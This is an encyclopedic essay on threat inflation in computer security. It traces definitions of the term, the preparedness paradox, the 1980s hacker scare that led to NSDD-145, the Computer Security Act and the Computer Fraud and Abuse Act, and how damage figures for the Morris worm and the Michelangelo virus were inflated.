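# Threat Inflation in Computer Security History and Its Policy Legacies

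## What threat inflation is and how it is judged

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis of the evidence would justify. The term comes from the study of American foreign policy, where the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003 brought it into general use, and writers on technology have since applied it to computers. Since the early 1980s, officials, companies and journalists have warned governments about teenage intruders, computer viruses, the Y2K bug, cyberterrorism and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings greatly overstated the danger. Others concerned understated threats, which are real dangers that decision-makers rated lower than the evidence available at the time supported. Governments responded to many of the warnings with laws, agencies and technical rules, and a fair number of these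 remain as policy legacies long after the scare has faded.

A few computing terms recur in these disputes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. If typing a five-thousand-character password into a login page gives a person control of the system, the missing length check is the vulnerability and a script that sends the long password is the exploit. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, so a count of flaws is a poor measure of attacks. A virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or disks, and it spreads when people share them. A worm also copies itself, but it spreads across a network without people sharing anything. Critical infrastructure means the systems on which the rest of society depends, such as power, water, banking and telephones.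 Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of one year is an ordinary one a few years later.

### The definition, part by part

The standard definition comes from Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on Iraq and the war on terror. They define threat inflation as "the attempt by elites to create concern for a threat" beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) applied the definition to computer security to argue that talk of cyberwar resembled the case for invading Iraq. Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the wording imperfect, and every part of it is open to dispute.

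The definition covers only an "attempt by elites", so a fear that spreads through the public without elite prompting falls outside it. Brito and Watkins count members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists, academics and intelligence officials among the possible inflators, each with their own motive. The word "attempt" is harder to apply because it suggests intent. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for cases where a politician sincerely believes a danger is massive and appeals to fear to get something done about it. Rosenberg treats misperception, where someone misjudges the danger and passes the misjudgement on, as separate from both.

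Benjamin Friedman, in the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, uses the term more broadly, so that it also covers people who do not lie. He imagines someone who warns a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches and tells true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, but never mentions how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. The broader usage is more practical for the history of computing, because private motives are seldom documented while claims usually are, and a sincere official can exaggerate as much as a cynical one. Rosenberg grants that sincere and cynical exaggeration are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended.

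A claim about a threat's scope covers how severe and how likely the harm would be. In Friedman's avalanche example, the error is about likelihood. Claims can also exaggerate scope by conflating different threats. Brito and Watkins observe that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones, which are far less destructive, so that the administration could use evidence of the likelier, smaller threat to support claims about the graver one. They see the same move in computing, where advocates cite espionage, or attacks that flood a website with traffic, to support claims about the power grid. The most extreme claims describe what Lawson, in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, calls cyber-doom scenarios, imagined attacks that bring down infrastructure on a mass scale and with it the economy or society itself. In *The Day After 2* (2026), Lawson objects that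 news media now treat such scenarios about AI as evidence in themselves.

A claim about how urgent a threat is can be false even when the claim about its scope is true. When Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Saddam Hussein could not be left with his supposed weapons for even a few more months, he was also arguing against further checking. False urgency does particular harm because it reduces the time available to test the rest of the case.

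The benchmark of a "disinterested analysis" causes the most problems. Realists, the scholars who explain foreign policy by states' uncertainty about one another, object that a threat can always be read in several ways and that usually nobody can say at the time which readings are implausible. Neutral analysts with good information are also scarce. Friedman notes that most information about security threats comes from government or analysts with ties to it.

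Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a partial way round this with four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit;
- worst-case assertions on a whole run of questions that have little to do with one another;
- a laxer standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence;
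- circular reasoning, as when the administration cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

An outsider can spot a circular argument, or a suspiciously consistent reliance on worst cases, without secret information. This weakens the realist objection but doesn't refute it.

Brito and Watkins would ask for verifiable evidence, which is easier to get in computing than in diplomacy. Their model case is Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in June 2010. It attacked a particular type of Siemens industrial controller, apparently to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges. Analysts took the code apart, and anyone with the skill can examine it. The code doesn't reveal what someone who later obtains a copy intends to do with it. Brito and Watkins note that Stuxnet proves such a weapon is possible but doesn't establish how likely anyone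 is to use one on a power grid.

### Wrong, unreasonable, or out of proportion

People who dismiss a warning as hype may mean that the forecast proved wrong, that it was unreasonable given what was known at the time, or that it was sound but the response was excessive. Each complaint calls for different evidence.

Forecasts often prove wrong without having been foolish. After 1945, many well-informed people expected a third world war, which was reasonable to fear but not to treat as certain. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes the ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". An article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) more fairly concludes that concern was obviously justified in the conditions of the time, but that hardly anyone seems to have considered that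 leaders who had just lived through one world war might manage to avoid another.

Iraq is the clearer case of an unreasonable forecast. Kaufmann found that information debunking nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. The CIA had investigated and rejected the report that Iraq tried to buy uranium in Niger. Energy Department experts had concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were unsuitable for uranium enrichment. Even if inspectors had later found a hidden bomb programme, the forecast would have been correct but still unreasonable given the evidence its makers had.

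Brito and Watkins want a second inquiry after the one into the threat, because a response can be disproportionate even when the forecast is sound. They would have officials follow the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies, which is to state the problem, show that the market or some other system has failed to deal with it, consider alternatives to regulation, and compare costs with benefits. They apply this to hijacked home computers, which criminals use to attack third parties. They accept that there may well be a market failure, because the owner doesn't bear all of the harm. But the owner bears some of it, so it is unclear whether self-interest already leads owners to protect their computers well enough.

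### Warning and danger

Warnings and dangers combine in four ways. "Danger" here has to mean the harm that would have followed if nobody had done anything, such as the harm from leaving a vulnerability unfixed in the software that runs a town's water pumps. Because this harm is counterfactual, nobody observes it directly.

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud warning** | Engineers tell the council that an outsider could shut off the pumps. A criminal gang already has a working exploit. | A contractor predicts a poisoned water supply within weeks. The flaw only lets an outsider change the colours on the control screen. |
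| **Little or no warning** | The waterworks manager files the engineers' report under routine maintenance. The gang's exploit works. | Nobody makes a fuss. The flaw sits in a feature that the town never installed. |

The contractor is inflating a threat only if the contractor could have found the facts about the control screen. Otherwise it is an honest mistake. Similarly, the manager has understated a threat because the report was on the desk. Without the report, the threat would have been a bad surprise, but the manager would not have understated it.

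Political incentives mostly favour loud warnings. Rosenberg observes that a politician usually faces worse consequences for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it, though Mitt Romney, a presidential candidate in 2012, was mocked for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical foe. Inside organisations, incentives can work against acting on warnings. Day and Dennis write in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness* that the most likely result of a credible warning with uncertain timing is that nothing happens. They cite the small response to Bill Gates's 2015 talk on pandemics. Their "paradox of preparedness" is a different idea from the preparedness paradox.

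### The preparedness paradox

If the council believes its engineers and repairs the pumps, the water keeps running, and residents see no difference from the year of the contractor's false alarm. In this preparedness paradox, successful precautions remove the evidence that they were needed, so the warning looks false afterwards. Juliette Kayyem, a disaster management specialist, explained it using the year 2000 date bug in an interview, KUNC's *The Devil Never Sleeps makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). In her account, people remember an overreaction because the preparation worked.

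Successful control of an epidemic can make the response look like an overreaction. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that sends a large share of its patients to intensive care. Hospitals would overflow at a very low rate of infection, so the authorities must keep infections even lower, and hardly anybody knows a patient personally. The worse the disease, the rarer it has to be if control succeeds, and the easier it becomes to mistake the absence of sick friends for proof that the authorities overreacted. Vaccination campaigns have the same problem. In *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, a public health physician complains that success in eradicating a disease amounts to "shooting yourself in the leg".

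A reader commenting on the forum post *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness* argues that early action gets credit only when it partly fails, because only then do people see the disaster it made less severe.

The paradox is real, but it is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose prediction failed. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, an essay on how similar overblown and successful responses look afterwards, mentions the joke about a man who sprinkles tiger repellent on the pavement and, when no tiger appears, declares that it works. Telling the two kinds of response apart takes more evidence than the absence of a disaster.

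### Three tests after the event

The obvious way to judge a warning is to compare the forecast with the outcome. This works well when nobody acted on the warning, or when the forecaster predicted disaster whatever anyone did. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish a false alarm from a successful precaution. It is also a weak test of a single forecast that came with a probability. If an alarmist gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance in a given year and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent, both expect a quiet year, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. If twenty unrelated warnings of this kind are all followed by quiet, the alarmist's figures give that record a probability of about 0.12 and the sceptic's about 0.82, nearly seven times as much. The test is therefore better for judging a forecaster's record than any one prediction, but few people keep such records. Adam Thierer, writing on the Technology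 Liberation Front blog, complained that those who inflate threats rarely answer for failed predictions, even though their alarms draw attention away from more serious risks.

A better way to estimate what would have happened without preparation is to compare places that prepared with places that did not. Epidemics suit this comparison because small differences in timing have large effects. If each infected person infects R others, waiting k rounds of infection makes an outbreak roughly R<sup>k</sup> times as large, or 32 times as large for R = 2 and five rounds. Contreras and colleagues describe how many people in regions that acted late against COVID-19 knew of severe cases at first hand. The best-known attempt in computing compares countries that spent heavily on the year 2000 bug with countries that spent little.

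Comparing places that prepared for a threat with places that did not can mislead, because they may differ in other ways. Those that expected the worst may have prepared the most, and a country with few computers has less to lose. Software companies also often send a repair made for worried customers to everyone else, who then look as if they had never needed it. If a danger would strike everywhere at once, there may be no unprepared place left for comparison.

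The remaining test is whether the evidence available at the time supported the forecast. This helps show whether the forecast was reasonable, but not whether it was right. Before the end of 1999, for instance, Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, reported that some US agencies had weakened their definitions of a critical system, that success rates were based on the agencies' own reports, and that local testing was bound to be incomplete. This gave readers reason to worry, regardless of what happened on 1 January 2000.

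This test depends on a record that can be incomplete or misread. Kaufmann describes an administration that publicised intelligence that supported its case and suppressed the rest, so a historian who used only what was public in 2002 would judge the forecast too kindly. In computer security, much of the evidence is secret. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, complained in 2011 that the government overprotected information about cyber threats. Hindsight also distorts how historians read the record, because they already know which memos turned out to matter.

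The survival of a law or an agency does not prove that creating it was a good or bad decision. Rosenberg points out that officials whose agency exists to fight a threat have a reason to keep that threat looking serious, and Friedman expects interests with a stake in a danger to keep promoting it, or a similar one, after it has gone. An agency can therefore outlast a danger that was never very large. It can also last because it does useful work, perhaps work its founders never intended, and a law passed in a panic sometimes turns out well by luck.

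## Teenage hackers and the first computer security laws, 1983 to 1987

America's first big scare about computer intruders began in 1983 with a group of teenagers in Milwaukee. By the end of 1987, Congress had passed two criminal statutes on computer misuse and a law on the security of government computers, and Ronald Reagan had signed a directive giving the military charge of much of the same field. The teenagers' influence on these measures is open to dispute, because officials had been worrying about computers for years and a Hollywood film about a boy who breaks into a military computer also opened in the summer of 1983.

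### The 414s

The teenagers called themselves the 414s after Milwaukee's telephone area code, copying local street gangs that named themselves after the streets they controlled. They used home computers and telephone modems, and they mostly wanted to find games and post the top scores. *Nervous System*, Kalat's column on technology and the law, describes one visit. On the evening of 9 May 1983, John F. Davis was working from home on the computers of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a centre of nuclear weapons research, when a user logged in as DEMO started sending him messages. DEMO seemed unsure what system he had reached, kept asking about games, and lost patience when Davis explained that the scientists didn't keep any there.

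Breaking in took little skill because computer makers printed standard passwords in their manuals and buyers often left them in place. When Los Alamos installed its system, nobody changed a standard password from a Digital Equipment Corporation manual, and the intruders used it to get in, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). They then created an account so they could return, and named it Joshua after the access code in the film *WarGames*.

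The group caused its most expensive damage on 3 June, when it entered a computer at the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where the username and password were both "test". The boys noticed that the system was logging their activity and accidentally deleted payment records while trying to delete the logs. Kalat puts the damage at $1,500. The hospital called the FBI, whose agents planted a Star Trek game on the system, waited for the boys to come back and play it, and traced the connection to their bedrooms.

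Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member whose family's lawyer had negotiated immunity for him, testified on 26 September 1983 before a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas. Representative Bill Nelson asked him when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, and Patrick answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The subcommittee also watched a clip from *WarGames*.

He gave the subcommittee sensible advice on defence. He said that nobody needed million-dollar security measures, that intruders could hardly have got in without a password, and that a computer might need more than ten years to discover a long one. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, added that most systems let a caller guess passwords indefinitely when they could disconnect him after three or five attempts. William Carney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether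 common sense among users would do more than a mass of new rules, and thought raising public awareness might be the government's greatest role.

### *WarGames* and the president

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, the day of the Sloan-Kettering break-in. Its hero dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, thinking it belongs to a games company, and nearly starts a third world war. The journalist Fred Kaplan credits the film with a change in American policy. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines extracts from his book *Dark Territory* with the memories of people involved.

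Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged for them to see the film at Camp David, where they watched it on 4 June. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, which ended when he signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

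The dates are consistent with Reagan's question having prompted NSDD-145, but they would also fit a routine revision. By October 1983, auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) had learned that the National Security Council was reviewing the existing policy on communications security. The review that produced NSDD-145 took nearly a year, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), so it began within a few months of Reagan's question. In *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Warren Reed of the GAO told Congress that the Defense Department had begun work on the directive before April 1984. He gave no starting date, so his testimony doesn't settle whether the work was already under way when Reagan saw the film.

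The idea of using the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, to help secure private ones predated the 1980s. Aftergood (2012), in *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, describes a secret order, NSDM-338, that Gerald Ford's national security adviser issued on 1 September 1976. Ford was worried that the Soviet Union was intercepting the calls of defence contractors and other important private institutions. The order called for a plan, written with help from the Defense Department and the NSA, to protect private microwave links, the radio relays that carried telephone calls. Jimmy Carter's successor order, PD-24 of 1977, divided responsibility for communications security between the NSA and the Department of Commerce so vaguely that the General Accounting Office (GAO) complained that neither agency's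 role was clear.

NSDD-145 replaced PD-24, continued its programmes and transferred its committees' work to new ones. Its opening paragraphs focus on foreign interception, as Ford's order had, but add terrorists and criminals as threats and computers as targets. Computer security was already a subject in Washington. The Defense Department had set up a computer security centre under the NSA in 1981, the GAO had reported on weak federal systems in 1982, and the Congressional Research Service had finished a 241-page study of computer security in February 1983, four months before the film opened.

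Ware, who had led a 1970 Pentagon study of the same dangers, advised the film's screenwriters. He assured them that someone could get into NORAD's computers, because staff left connections open so that they could work from home at weekends. Through the film, a warning that specialists had been giving for over a decade reached a president. That probably explains why the White House acted when it did, and perhaps why it gave computers such prominence, but not why it gave the job to the NSA. Drafts dated before June 1983, if any survive, would show whether the White House would have acted without the film.

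Kaplan also reports that Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the NSA. Latham was then put in charge of drafting the directive, and his draft gave the NSA control. His stake in the remedy is a reason to check his assessment of the danger, but not to reject it.

### What NSDD-145 ordered

The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information. It also required them to protect, in proportion to the threat, "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It offered private companies only encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, assistance.

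A steering group of cabinet members under the national security adviser supervised the work. Below it, Latham chaired an interagency committee with 22 voting members, ten of them from the Defense Department. The secretary of defense carried out the committee's policies. The director of the NSA, as "National Manager", could assess how vulnerable government systems were and review and approve all security standards, but he needed the approval of another agency's head to inspect its facilities.

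The declassified text of Latham's language gave the NSA considerable authority over federal systems and an advisory role in private ones. It doesn't support Kaplan's claim that, had Congress let the language stand, the agency would have watched over the security of every computer in America, including personal ones. The interagency committee met, and Latham testified before Congress as its chairman, though *MEL Magazine* states that privacy concerns stopped it from ever forming.

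The main difficulty was the word "sensitive". Reed told Congress that the directive was a step in the right direction but didn't define the term, which could be read broadly to cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, flight safety data or the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. He also expected confusion over who was in charge, because earlier statutes had already made the Office of Management and Budget, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration responsible for federal computers.

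In October 1986 the steering group adopted a very broad definition of sensitive but unclassified information. Poindexter (1986) issued it as Reagan's national security adviser in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. The category now covered information whose loss or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests", including economic, financial, agricultural and technological ones. The policy also bound contractors. But it let agency heads decide what counted as sensitive, and asked them to consult the NSA's director as appropriate.

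Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. The president of Mead Data Central, which ran the LEXIS and NEXIS databases, feared that the government would restrict the sale of information that was already public. This fear had some basis, since some federal officials had shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of such databases. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the loss of public access, and a representative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers feared that the policy would hinder the exchange of scientific results. In March 1987 Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, withdrew the policy after negotiating with the House committees.

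### The Computer Security Act

By then Glickman had introduced the bill that became the Computer Security Act of 1987. The case for better security on federal computers was strong and had little to do with teenage hackers. In 1985 the GAO had surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, destruction, error, fraud or waste. Only two of the 25 offered adequate training. A later review of nine systems under development found that eight of the nine agencies had done no risk analysis.

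The dispute was about which agency should be responsible for securing the government's civilian computers. Latham and General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that a second programme in a civilian agency would duplicate work that the NSA already did well. Their opponents didn't want a secretive military agency setting rules for tax records and pensions. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who had written the main law on federal computer purchasing, said that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Glickman also objected that, by calling its policy a national security directive, the administration could avoid the public notice and congressional oversight that would apply to an ordinary regulation.

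Kammer told the committee that the bill would make the two agencies complementary. He also admitted that the NSA had technical skills that his bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. In response, the committee gave the bureau the authority and let it use the NSA's expertise. The bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged that they suited civilian needs. The administration accepted this arrangement in May 1987.

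| | Under NSDD-145 | Under the Computer Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Classified systems | NSA | NSA |
| Standards for sensitive, unclassified information in federal systems | The NSA's director reviewed and approved them | The standards bureau wrote them and the secretary of commerce issued them |
| Deciding which information was sensitive | Undefined in 1984; left to agency heads in 1986 | Each agency identified its sensitive systems within six months |
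| Privately owned information | Government advised and assisted the owners | Agencies gained no power to restrict it |

Agencies also had to write a security plan for each sensitive system within a year and train the people who managed or used it. A new advisory board gave industry and outside experts a regular way to advise the bureau. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the bureau's extra costs at $4 million to $5 million a year, with another $20 million to $25 million across the government in the first year.

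The act's own definition of "sensitive" was also broad, and the engineers' representative complained about that too. But the act limited how officials could use the label. It identified the information that the bureau's standards should protect, and a clause barred agencies from using it to withhold records or control private data. On paper this settled the question of civilian control. In practice the bureau still depended on the NSA's expertise, a weakness that mattered in the 1990s when the government promoted the NSA-designed Clipper chip.

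### Insiders and the computer crime law

Glickman's subcommittee had concluded in its April 1984 report on the hearings that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access to the computers, although the media kept concentrating on hackers. Glickman's covering letter, however, began with hackers who had outwitted corporations and government agencies, and warned that electronic intruders could disrupt air traffic control.

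The finding rested mainly on expert testimony. Ware, the film's adviser, told the members that the technical threat to business was minimal for now and that the big threat was people within the system. He cited a file of computer crimes that Donn Parker kept at the research institute SRI International, in which authorised users had committed the great majority of the offences. Such a file can mislead because it contains only crimes that somebody noticed. Parker said that most of his 1,100 cases had been discovered by accident and that victims were reluctant to report losses. An American Bar Association survey and an inspector general's study of federal fraud later pointed to insiders too, but they also counted known cases.

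Insiders were still the more likely threat in 1984. Parker quoted an estimate that only 120,000 to 180,000 home computers in the country had modems, which limited how many outsiders could try to break in. But he predicted more sophisticated break-ins as skills spread, and Ware thought technical attacks would matter more once companies had dealt with their own staff.

The subcommittee wanted Congress to charter a national commission to study the scope and nature of the threats, privacy, computer crime and the weaknesses of critical systems, and to propose a policy framework. It argued that no single agency or congressional committee could handle all of these issues. Jack Hancock of Wells Fargo Bank warned that a commission preoccupied with national security would neglect ordinary commercial problems. In June 1985 Reed noted that Congress had still not acted on the proposal.

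Congress passed a criminal law in October 1984. In *Can Our Kids Hack It With Computers?*, Alper (2014) cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte's argument that *WarGames* supplied much of the impetus and framework for the hearings behind the law. Alper considers the law to be based on a mischaracterisation of young hackers. The film clip at the hearing supports the point about framing. But the impetus was older, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) pointed out in 1986 that Congress had been examining computer crime for a decade.

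The law also had a real gap. When Glickman asked the FBI whether deliberately entering someone else's computer was itself a crime, Floyd Clarke, an assistant director, replied that it was not necessarily a federal one if the intruder did no damage and took no information. The 1984 act filled only part of this gap. It made unauthorised access to classified information a felony, and unauthorised access to information held by financial institutions or the federal government a misdemeanour. It would not have covered the 414s' most damaging break-in, at Sloan-Kettering, which was neither a bank nor a government agency.

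The amendments of October 1986, the U.S. Congress's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), went a good deal further. They introduced the term "Federal interest computer", which covered computers used by the government or a financial institution and also any computer involved in an offence that used machines in more than one state. The main offences were now:

- obtaining classified information or protected financial records without authorisation, or by exceeding it;
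- intentionally entering a government computer without authorisation, if the machine was exclusively for government use or the intrusion affected the government's use of it;
- using unauthorised access to a federal interest computer to commit fraud, unless the only thing obtained was use of the computer;
- intentionally entering a federal interest computer without authorisation and altering or destroying information or blocking its use, if this caused losses of $1,000 or more within a year or could affect someone's medical care;
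- trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

The law now covered accidents like the one at Sloan-Kettering. A call from Wisconsin to New York involved computers in two states, and the $1,500 loss was above the threshold. The law required the entry to be intentional but didn't state the same requirement for the damage, so deleting the records by mistake could still be a crime. A first offence carried up to five years in prison. A boy who only wanted to play games was not committing fraud under the act, but he could still be guilty of trespass if the computer belonged to the government.

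Employees who exceeded their authorisation could be prosecuted for fraud and for taking secrets or financial records, but the offence of damaging data applied only to people who entered *without* authorisation. On its wording, it did not cover an employee who logged in legitimately and wrecked the files, even though Congress's own subcommittee had considered insiders the most dangerous group.

Several witnesses had hoped that a criminal statute would deter people. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services interviewed people convicted of computer fraud against federal agencies. Many had never thought about being caught or had considered the chance minimal, and most knew about their agency's security measures and thought them weak. Better controls at work were likely to do more than longer sentences for such people. The training and security plans in the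 1987 act addressed the problem the subcommittee had identified more closely than the criminal law did.

Congress never defined "access" or "without authorization", two terms central to the criminal law. *Computer Fraud*, a compilation of the statute, shows that Congress did define "computer", but so broadly that it had to exclude automated typewriters and hand-held calculators by name. The statute defined "exceeds authorized access" as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that the user was "not entitled" to obtain or alter, but left open who decides the entitlement. An employer's policy, a password or the terms printed on a login screen might settle it. Witnesses had asked for precision. Robert Morris of Bell Telephone Laboratories told Glickman's subcommittee that it was unclear whether mere intrusion was a crime, and that he would welcome a clearer definition. Courts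 were still arguing over these terms decades later, as prosecutors applied the law to conduct very different from that of the 414s.

The act also didn't define "loss", although the $1,000 threshold made it part of the crime. At the hearings, Glickman had asked Clarke whether the delay and expense of restoring a system would count as damage, and Clarke said that any new legislation would need to look at what the term meant. Three years later, the act still left unclear whether a victim could count staff time, the price of new security equipment or the value of a document that someone had merely copied.

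## How damage and attack figures were produced

Two years after Congress left "loss" undefined in the 1986 act, the Morris worm caused losses that nobody could estimate to within a factor of a hundred, but officials and reporters wanted a number and got one. Well-known figures for the worm, the Michelangelo virus, attacks on the Pentagon and the cost of cybercrime were all produced in much the same way. Somebody multiplied a small count to cover a far larger population, and other people dropped the cautions as they repeated the result.

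### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet on 2 November 1988. His father was the Robert Morris who had asked Glickman's subcommittee for a clearer definition of computer intrusion. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), several sites reported the worm at nine that evening, Eastern time, and by early morning it had infected thousands of machines, with cases at most of the country's major research centres. It had four ways of getting into a computer:

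- It used a debugging feature in Sendmail, a program for delivering mail, that let a distant user send the machine instructions to run.
- It sent an overlong request to Fingerd, a program that gave out users' full names and telephone extensions. Fingerd didn't check the length, which is the same mistake as a login page that accepts a five-thousand-character password.
- It guessed passwords. An earlier study of more than 100 password files had shown that the account name and a couple of variations on it were enough to guess up to 30 per cent of them.
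- It exploited lists of trusted computers, whose users could log in without a password. Once one machine on a local network had the worm, its neighbours soon had it too.

The worm did its damage by filling computers with copies of itself; it didn't delete or alter any files. Morris had written each new copy to look for one already running, and one of the two would then shut down. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking an existing copy, so Morris had about one in seven new copies skip the check and keep running. That rate was far too high for a program that spread so fast. Copies piled up, each guessing passwords and looking for new targets, until the machines had little capacity left for their users. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both software flaws within two days, and by Friday evening most sites were clean.

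Nobody had the job of counting infected machines, so there was never an official total. Newspapers reported 6,000. According to the GAO, this number came from an estimate at MIT that the worm had reached 10 per cent of the institute's machines, which someone then applied to all 60,000 machines on the Internet. However, the worm infected only two types of computer, Digital Equipment's VAX and Sun's Sun-3, and their share of the machines varied from site to site, so MIT's rate is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. A researcher at Harvard who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. This may be an undercount, because many sites had disconnected themselves to escape the worm, and some were still offline almost a month later, so the researcher may not have reached the people with the most infections to report.

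The same researcher put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated theirs at $72,500 and $100,000, mainly in staff time. Their combined $172,500 is more than the low end of the range, so either the laboratories overcounted or the true total was higher than $100,000. The high end works out to more than $3,000 for each of 3,000 machines, which is a lot for computers that most sites had cleaned within two days, though many people might share one machine and lose work when it stopped.

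The total hardly mattered to prosecutors, because the law's threshold was only $1,000. The GAO had doubted whether the 1986 act covered the case, since a program that only slowed a computer might not "prevent" anyone from using it. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris in 1990. The appeals court upheld the verdict and ruled that the government had to prove he meant to enter the machines, but not that he meant to harm them.

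The GAO gave the figure of "up to 6,000" on its report's opening pages, qualified by "reportedly", and explained its doubts in a later chapter. People who repeated the number tended to omit both the qualifier and the doubts. Stanford University's *The Social Impact of Viruses* states that the worm disabled approximately six thousand computers. Botezatu (2008), in *The NSA versus Morris*, an article on an antivirus company's site, credits the GAO with a damage estimate of $10 million to $100 million, but the highest estimate in the GAO's report is $10 million.

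### CERT

The main institutional response to the worm was the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the Internet's predecessor, set it up in mid-November 1988, about two weeks after the outbreak. The reasons for creating it did not depend on the number of infected machines and would have been the same if the worm had infected 2,000. During the outbreak, people had not known whom to tell. Los Alamos, which had no expert on the Unix operating system on site, received conflicting advice about repairs and couldn't tell which to trust. Disconnecting from the network stopped the worm but also cut administrators off from the messages that explained how to remove it, so they used the telephone and fax instead. At a meeting on 8 November, researchers and administrators from the affected sites asked for a central place to report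 problems and get solutions.

CERT began with five people at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and could call on more than 100 specialists. DARPA gave it the job of coordinating the response to emergencies, passing on information about vulnerabilities and repairs, and encouraging precautions. It could recommend measures but not order them. The GAO thought this was too little and wanted the president's science adviser to set up an interagency group to make security policy for the whole Internet. Part of the trouble was that several software vendors had not supplied repairs for the two flaws more than a month after the worm.

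DARPA expected to fund CERT for only three to five years, until Internet users saw its value and other funding arrived. CERT, now called the CERT Coordination Center, is still based at the Software Engineering Institute. Other government and company response teams, many modelled on it, now handle most emergencies, and the centre concentrates on vulnerabilities. People who find a flaw can report it to the centre, whose staff put them in touch with the affected vendors, help arrange a fix and publish a notice.

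### Michelangelo

The Michelangelo virus was real and destructive. It lived in a disk's boot sector, which a PC reads when it starts, and it reached a hard disk when somebody started the PC with an infected floppy disk in the drive. It did its damage on 6 March, the artist's birthday, when, according to Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later*, an infected PC overwrote critical data on its boot disk and made the contents almost impossible to recover. Several companies had shipped the virus by accident. In December 1991 the PC maker Leading Edge sent out up to 500 infected computers, and in March 1992 Intel found the virus in 839 packages of its network software.

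*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger 1992) is a scornful critic's day-by-day record of the coverage of the Michelangelo virus, and it quotes the news agencies at length. It reports that on 29 January 1992 John McAfee, head of the antivirus company McAfee Associates, told UPI that Michelangelo accounted for about 6,000 infection reports in the previous year. He added that each report stood for a site, which might have one infected machine or a hundred. That would put the total anywhere from 6,000 to 600,000 machines. On 11 February Reuters, citing McAfee, reported that five million PCs worldwide had the virus. Unless most affected sites had never reported, that figure would require an average of more than 800 infected machines per site.

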